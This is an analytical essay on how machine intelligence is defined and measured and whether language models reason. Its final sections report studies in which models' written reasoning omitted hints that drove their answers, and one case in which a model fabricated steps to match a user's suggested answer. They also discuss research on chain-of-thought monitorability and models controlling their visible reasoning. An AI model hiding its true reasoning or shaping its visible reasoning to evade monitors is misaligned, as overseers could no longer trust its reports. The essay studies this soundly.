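- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze, a card game or a market, as long as a computer could simulate it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
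- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ(π) is the weighted sum, which Legg and Hutter take as the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.1. An agent that earned 0.5 and 0.9 would score only about 0.09, although it can cope with both. Legg and Hutter deliberately gave simpler environments more weight, as a version of Occam's razor. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so they can still matter as a group.

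The formula has no terms for language, memory or eyesight, so it doesn't require human categories to apply to machines. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer could run can get almost the highest possible score if the language is chosen to suit it. Someone therefore still has to decide which environments matter most.

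### Learning a new game

An agent with every skill built in would do as well on Legg and Hutter's formula as one that had to learn them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence this way, arguing that a high score on a task shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure gives a system more credit when new tasks differ more from what it has met before, and less when it started with more knowledge or needed more practice. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the faster learner has shown more intelligence.

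Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that is about as broadly capable as people. The first two tests use coloured-grid puzzles like those in Mitchell's ConceptARC. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says on its *Leaderboard* that these two measured "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

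When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best language models scored under 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapted harness, was the first model to reach 100%.

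Models can also solve nearly all of the older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25%, from 24.03% the year before.

The gap between the two harnesses is large enough to change what someone would conclude about a model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. When the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, its scores tripled. A person playing the game remembers why she made her last move, so the adapted harness is arguably the fairer comparison. Treating the lower score as the limit of what the model can do would be an auxiliary oversight, in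 Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

These results show that the best models can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind in about as few moves as people, but not how much practice the models needed beforehand. Chollet's definition counts all of a system's earlier experience, but the test counts only actions within the game, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but denies that it proves AGI, because nobody knows how robust the ability is outside such tests. Dhar and colleagues found in 2025 that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests weren't necessarily the ones that users preferred in LMArena, where people vote on answers. That is a weaker objection, because users may prefer an answer for its tone.

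Chollet's definition applies to any learner, but his tests favor learners that start with human-like knowledge. The games rely on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, which people have from early in life. A system without that idea would do badly even if it learned very quickly in other surroundings. ARC Prize also checks that people can solve every game, and it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Using humans as the baseline makes sense because comparing how efficiently two systems learn requires knowing what each started with, and human starting knowledge is the best studied.

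### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) openly use a human standard, defining AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the same theory Freiesleben proposed using for reasoning, and made each worth ten points.

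| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could, for example, summarise the ending of a novel that a user had shown it the day before. Both lost all their points for accurate recall because they often made things up. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project lists scores only for these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores for a leading model from the 2025 table. By then GPT-5 was well behind the best models, so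 its 57% no longer showed what the best models could do.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead changes the average so that low scores count for more. For ability scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati averages over a range of such means, from ordinary to harmonic, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the total) to 24%.

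The stricter number is less exact than it looks. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with about a millionth and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With a trillionth, it would be about 4%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2 (10% and 18% for two versions of the model), but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

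A list of human abilities is a reasonable way to test whether a machine matches an adult, but it is harder to defend as an account of what intelligence is in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the use of very long prompts in place of memory, or web search in place of recall. People also use notebooks and libraries, so it would be anthropocentric to dismiss these methods just because a brain works differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make a better argument when they say that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that take days or weeks. That objection would no longer apply if long prompts became cheaper and worked on such tasks.

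### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that takes the human approach. It lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

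Burnell and colleagues propose three stages of testing. Researchers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an independent body has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school. Finally, they draw up a profile showing the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The paper contains profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

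Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one idealised adult, whereas a sample of people shows how much individuals vary and how hard some standards are to meet. Burnell and colleagues discuss a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which most people would not do. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would.

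Burnell and colleagues are more cautious than Hendrycks and colleagues about applying human categories to machines. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems and that machines will have processes people lack. They judge a system by what it achieves, regardless of how, and test it together with its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends partly on its harness.

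*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong when a human category is applied to a model. In one of its tests, which psychologists use to measure working memory, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard version with pictures, and did almost perfectly when they could see a list of their past moves. The models always had that list, yet several scored close to zero on the same version.

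Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the information, whereas models struggle to use information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that added no new information, so part of its difficulty may have been reading the picture. Either way, a low score on this test doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

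### The general factor in people

The number of people who are above the median in everything depends on how strongly human abilities correlate, and they correlate quite strongly. Since Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found positive correlations among very different mental tests. A common summary of these correlations is the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. General factors (usually called g) from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and a person's level of g helps predict education, job performance and health.

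Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is this statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain or a particular network within it.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson thought that test scores could correlate without a single common cause, because tests can share many small processes. If ten tests each draw on a random 50 of 100 unrelated mental processes, any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component will then account for about 55% of the variation, well within the human range, even if no process contributes to all ten tests. A person's total score would still be useful for prediction, even though it wouldn't reflect a single cause.

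### One factor in language models

Researchers have found an even stronger pattern in language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer recounts, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and compared them with random data to decide how many factors to keep. They found only one, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

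Krakauer asked whether this has changed over time. He compiled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the entries were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. He also divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (a harder mathematics test), and HumanEval (a programming test).

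| Release period | Number of models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer suggests that general intelligence in AI peaked when every company was building larger versions of the same design, then declined as companies began to specialise.

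The samples are far too small to establish this. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't test the last period statistically, and none of the tests he could run confirmed a second factor. His better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between them, but seven models per period are still too few to rule out chance.

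The benchmarks may also have become too easy to distinguish the models. When most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another. The general factor would then appear to shrink even if the models were as uniform as before.

Krakauer also infers that, beneath the general factor, models gain in one area at the expense of another. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks count almost equally in that component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above average on one must be below average on others, so the correlations would average about −0.25 whether or not there were trade-offs.

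His positive results are more interesting because they go against this tendency. MATH still correlated at 0.59 with a test of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K at 0.53 with HumanEval. Hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may therefore be partly separate in models, but results from 19 models are only weak evidence for this.

### Size, release date and training text

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size could similarly make scores on different benchmarks correlate. If size explained 80% of the variance between models in each of two otherwise unrelated skills, those skills would correlate at 0.8, close to the average correlation of 0.82 among Krakauer's benchmarks.

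Release date can also produce a general factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the pattern but probably not most of it. This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of model size, since companies often release large and small models on the same day.

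Shared training text is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies also prepare their models for the same well-known benchmarks. Two skills might improve together in every model just because the same websites contain examples of both. Researchers could test this by training models of equal size on deliberately different collections.

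Kearns separates size from ability with what he calls a structured capabilities model. Ordinary factor analysis ignores size. The rival method, based on scaling laws, takes account of size but treats every score as if it contained no error. Kearns combines them in two steps:

- A model's size helps predict its level on each of several abilities.
- Those abilities predict its benchmark scores, with some allowance for error.

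Abilities can then rise together because they all depend on size, and two models of the same size can still differ in what they are good at. Kearns fitted this to results from a public leaderboard of open models. After adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model, it described the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests he had held back better than the scaling-law method did.

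This is good evidence that researchers don't need a general factor to explain why models' scores are correlated. It undermines the inference from one dominant factor to one underlying ability, because several separate abilities that all grow with size would also produce a dominant factor. Differences in size may still reflect real differences in ability. An eight-year-old knows more words than a four-year-old, and a bigger network may likewise be more intelligent than a smaller one. The method is also hard to apply to companies' best models, because companies seldom publish their size.

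### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac doubt that their factor should be called "intelligence" for another reason. Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has learned. A chemistry exam measures achievement, and a pupil who has never studied chemistry will fail it however clever she is. The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems without relying on what one has learned. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought their factor resembled crystallised intelligence and found little evidence of the fluid kind. They proposed the term "artificial general achievement".

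Their case is strong for the benchmarks they used. A language model has read far more than any student, and its score on an exam-style benchmark depends heavily on what it has read. Haznitrama and colleagues also provide slight evidence that ordinary benchmarks leave something out. They gave models a version of Raven's matrices, picture puzzles that psychologists use to measure fluid intelligence. Across six models, the puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.09 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, these figures could change a lot if more were tested.

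"Achievement" is a less convincing description of success on ARC-AGI-3. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is doing much of what Cattell meant by fluid intelligence, unless its developers trained it on very similar games. Ilić and Gignac could accept this and keep their view of the general factor, which they derived from other tests. Language models may well have both extensive achievement and some fluid ability, and a single factor would not separate the two.

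### Tim Crane's objection to any scale

In an interview for Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane rejects the search for the nature of intelligence. He says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", and that we judge whether people think or act intelligently by standards that depend on the situation. Someone who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. He considers it a narrow stipulation to use the word only for what IQ tests measure. He accepts that there are real questions about people's cognitive capacities, but he thinks no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and he concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence either.

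The general factor shows that one number is a useful summary of how people differ on certain tests. This doesn't refute his view, because the same number might not be useful for comparing a person with a crow, whose abilities may correlate in other ways or not at all.

Dhar and colleagues, writing before Crane's interview, suggest a way to keep the measurements without the scale. They separate three assumptions that people often make together: that AI systems should do well on a wide range of tasks, that there is a fixed list of tasks that matter, and that intelligence is a real property underlying success on them. They keep only the first, which they call generality. In its simplest form, a system's generality is its average performance over the tasks it might face.

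Two systems can have the same average even if one fails easy tasks and the other fails only hard ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes are spread. A system with a narrower spread counts as more general, since it reliably solves everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it. This works only for systems with similar averages, because a system that could solve only the easiest tasks would also have a very narrow spread and count as extremely general.

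Crane could reply that someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, so the measure still depends on a value judgement. That is correct, and Legg and Hutter face the same difficulty in choosing a programming language. But some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, and higher on seven, so no choice of weights among those abilities would put GPT-4 ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which also requires many separate comparisons but no single scale.

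This reply has limits. GPT-5 knows more chemistry than a ten-year-old but, unlike a ten-year-old, it couldn't remember yesterday's conversation on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give to chemistry and to memory. Crane seems to be right about cases like this, which include most comparisons between people, animals and present machines.

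## Reasoning: what the word requires and what models do

Crane's objection to a scale of intelligence has less force against reasoning, because someone can ask whether a system reasons without ranking it against people or crows. The answer depends on what reasoning consists of. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how reasoning ability correlates with other abilities, which leaves that question open. Four other definitions turn up in arguments about AI, and each seems to demand more than the one before:

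- The output definition: a system reasons if it reliably produces conclusions that follow from the information it has.
- The causal definition: it must also reach its conclusions by intermediate steps, and those steps must cause the answer.
- The general-rule definition: the steps must also follow rules that work on unfamiliar content, such as blickets and daxes.
- The taking definition: the system must also take its premises to support its conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason.

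A pocket calculator satisfies the output definition for sums. A student who copies an answer and then makes up the working fails the causal definition, however good the working looks.

The output definition is too strict in one respect. *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (Boghossian, 2019) treats reasoning as a psychological transition, for example from one belief to another, whether or not it is justified. A gambler who concludes that black is due because red has come up five times is reasoning, though badly. On this account, a wrong answer doesn't show that a model failed to reason, so critics who cite wrong answers need to say which definition they are using.

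### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The taking definition comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian's 2012 proposal that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" (quoted in Hlobil, *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*). Boghossian's example is someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet.

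The condition is meant to separate inference from mere causation. When a gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", this may cause him to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". He hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, because he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of anyone's suffering.

It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief, the person thinking about the rain needs a third belief, that her first two support the conclusion. If getting from these three beliefs to the conclusion is also an inference, she needs a fourth belief, that the first three support the conclusion, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll described a regress like this in 1895, in a dialogue where a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles writes down and still won't draw the conclusion.

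Refusing to call the extra belief a premise doesn't stop the regress, which follows as long as we assume that a thinker must appreciate each link before she can use it. Appealing to a rule doesn't help much either, because to follow "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q", she has to recognise that the rule applies to rain and streets, which looks like another inference.

Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition, and compares inferring with acting for a reason. A woman who opens her umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason, and she doesn't seem to need the further thought that rain is a reason to open it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* likewise denies that the thinker has to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion. On that view, the thinker treats the premises as support simply by inferring from them.

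Hlobil also rejects the condition but keeps an idea that made it attractive. He thinks any account of inference has to explain why nobody can rationally draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad. It would be very odd, for example, to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference." This suggests a weaker requirement, that a reasoner gives up a conclusion when it sees that the step to it fails. This requirement doesn't start a regress, since the reasoner needn't think about the step unless something goes wrong.

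Ordinary human reasoning often doesn't meet the strong condition. Boghossian sorts inferences into grades. He says that an adult usually draws the conclusion about the streets at once, with no apparent taking state, although she could think about whether the premises support it. He puts children's inferences in a lower grade, such as that of a boy playing hide and seek who sees his friend's bicycle. But he calls both inference. Anyone who says a model doesn't reason, on the grounds that it lacks a taking state, should therefore be prepared to say the same of children and of adults who draw conclusions at once.

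### Letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

The general-rule definition is easier to test, because researchers can keep a rule and change the content. One well-known series of tests used letter puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" Most people say ijkm, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many analogies of this and other kinds without worked examples.

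*Response* (2023) raised the possibility that GPT-3 was reciting its training text. The paper used new puzzles, for example ones with bigger gaps between letters, such as a, c, e. People still did well on them, but GPT-3 didn't.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell went further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They shuffled between two and twenty letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. If e and m swap places, for example, abcd changes to abcm and ijkl changes to ijke, so anyone who relies on the ordinary alphabet will give the wrong answer. People's accuracy stayed high, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The simplest symbol puzzles had only 40 trials per result, so their margin of error is up to about 15 percentage points. The slightly harder ones had 420, which reduces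 the margin to about 5 points.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models can generalise to shuffled alphabets too. They attributed the models' trouble with these puzzles to difficulty counting, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It did about as well as people.

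This reply is fairly good, because the code looks up positions but the model still has to work out that the rule is "replace the last letter with the one that follows it in this alphabet". However, Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could mostly identify the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The models had the information but often failed to use it in the puzzle, which counts against their having a dependable general rule.

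All of this concerns models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the same kind of inference, and later systems can solve nearly all of them.

### Arithmetic with an irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, ran a similar test with school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

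The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 94.9% on the original problems to 77.4%. The researchers suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training text.

For the best models, the results with changed numbers are only weak evidence for that suggestion. o1-preview still scored 92.7% with new names and numbers. Even if a model had a 95% chance of solving each problem, its score would vary by luck alone between sets of 100, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

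The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, though people make the same mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told children aged seven to nine that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most calculated an answer from the numbers. They had learned that every number in a school problem is meant to be used, and a model could easily learn the same habit from text. These children could reason, but they were applying a rule about schoolwork where it didn't apply.

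The results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because by 2025 models were solving newly written Olympiad problems, which also require the solver to decide which facts matter.

### Towers of Hanoi and impossible river crossings

Apple researchers tested models on harder tasks in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs has 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

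"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar ordinary models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Giving the models the correct procedure didn't help much. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had space for more.

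*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the human author credits to Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that these results don't reveal a basic limit on reasoning. It makes several objections:

- The models had to list every move, and long lists don't fit in the space allowed. At about ten tokens (pieces of words) a move, 13 discs need some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of about 64,000.
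- Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the scoring program counted each as a failure.
- The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has many moves but little to decide, whereas crossing a river takes fewer moves and more searching.
- When the models could answer with a short program that prints the moves, they did well even with 15 discs.

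The point about impossible puzzles is correct. The point about space explains the failures at 13 discs but not the earlier ones at 8 or 10. The success with programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could have memorised a Tower of Hanoi program, which programming textbooks often include.

A small, constant chance of error on each move would explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will finish 8 discs in 77% of attempts, 10 discs in 36%, and 12 discs in 2%. Its accuracy per move stays the same, even though a graph of these results looks like a sudden loss of ability. A person writing out the 4,095 moves for 12 discs by hand would also make a mistake somewhere. Accumulated errors don't explain failures on short puzzles, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't complete a solvable river crossing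 that takes 11.

Later work supports both sides to some extent. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Models solved river crossings with over 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 discs. That November, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model and let several copies vote. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result shows that reliable single steps can add up to a very long solution, but it doesn't show that the model could have planned one.

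### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems can now handle long chains of steps in the hardest kind of mathematics too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for many values of s, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

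Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, to make sure the proof was not of a slightly different statement. They then ran several independent checking programs on the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one program accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines followed within a week and also passed.

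This establishes more firmly than any benchmark score could that the output definition is met for that theorem. Recall cannot explain the whole result, because no complete proof existed for a model to memorise. But the result does not show how much of the reasoning was Claude's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he had the two of them work on combining two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. The timeline starts with a result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge admits that he has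 little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages.

So Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did much of the technical work and had some of the ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent results from AI, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding it. In August 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had described a result about the zeta function that came from a request to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude couldn't prove it, but it found something new while trying, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

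Lean also helped by rejecting every faulty step, which kept errors from accumulating, as voting did for the discs. Most other fields have no such checker. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models might solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

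In a review finished before the proof appeared, Freire and colleagues found too little support for attributing human-like reasoning to language models. They cite studies in which models depended on familiar associations and failed even though their internal states contained the information they needed. The proof doesn't refute those studies, but it makes it very hard to argue that models only repeat familiar patterns. Mathematicians can't get from known results to a new theorem by association alone, and the checkers would have caught any step that merely sounded right.

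The proof is a strange case for the taking definition. In late November 2026, nobody had a complete version that a person could read. Rubinstein's guide to it is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. If reasoning requires someone to appreciate how the premises support the conclusion, then either Claude appreciated this, at least one step at a time, or parts of the proof were produced without anyone reasoning. Lean's checkers can't have supplied the appreciation, because they test whether each step follows, but hardly anyone would say that they take anything to be so.

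### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A finished proof doesn't show how a model found it, so the causal definition needs other evidence. Most of that evidence concerns the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. This text is likely to matter because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back lets it do more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes current reasoning models as using their written steps extensively in this way, but it also collects examples from leading systems where the visible reasoning doesn't match the answer or action that follows.

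Researchers can test faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, by planting a hint. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

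These figures show that the text often omits a cause of the answer, but not that the text had no effect. A juror might follow a careful argument and also be swayed by the defendant's expensive suit, without mentioning the suit. To find out whether the written steps affect the answer, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

In 2025, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen sentence and let the model continue many times, with and without that sentence. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits are needed for 66666 in base 16. Each 6 becomes four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero, so the answer is 19. The model was likely to answer 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. After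 that sentence, it usually reached 19. Most sentences made little difference, and those that set out a plan or expressed a doubt tended to matter most.

Whether a model's written steps contribute to its answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. If a model can answer an easy question immediately, the steps it writes may do nothing. In a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, Emmons and colleagues found that when a task was too hard to do without writing, models had trouble hiding what they were doing from someone who read the text. On a hard problem, written reasoning can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer.

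### Steps that nobody writes down

Under the causal definition, reasoning steps don't have to be written down, just as a person can add without paper. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some unwritten steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of activity representing Texas appeared first and helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step was a cause of the answer. The trace also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used some association as well as inference.

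The same researchers found evidence of planning. Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the line, its activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Another trace supports the sceptics. The researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't do, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote plausible steps that led to 4, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value. The hint had already determined the answer, so the written steps had no effect on it. The researchers said their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how common each pattern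 is.

Models are getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what a chain of thought shows. Unwritten reasoning improved as a model's perplexity fell, and with some changes to the network's design. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Further training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase control over the visible reasoning.

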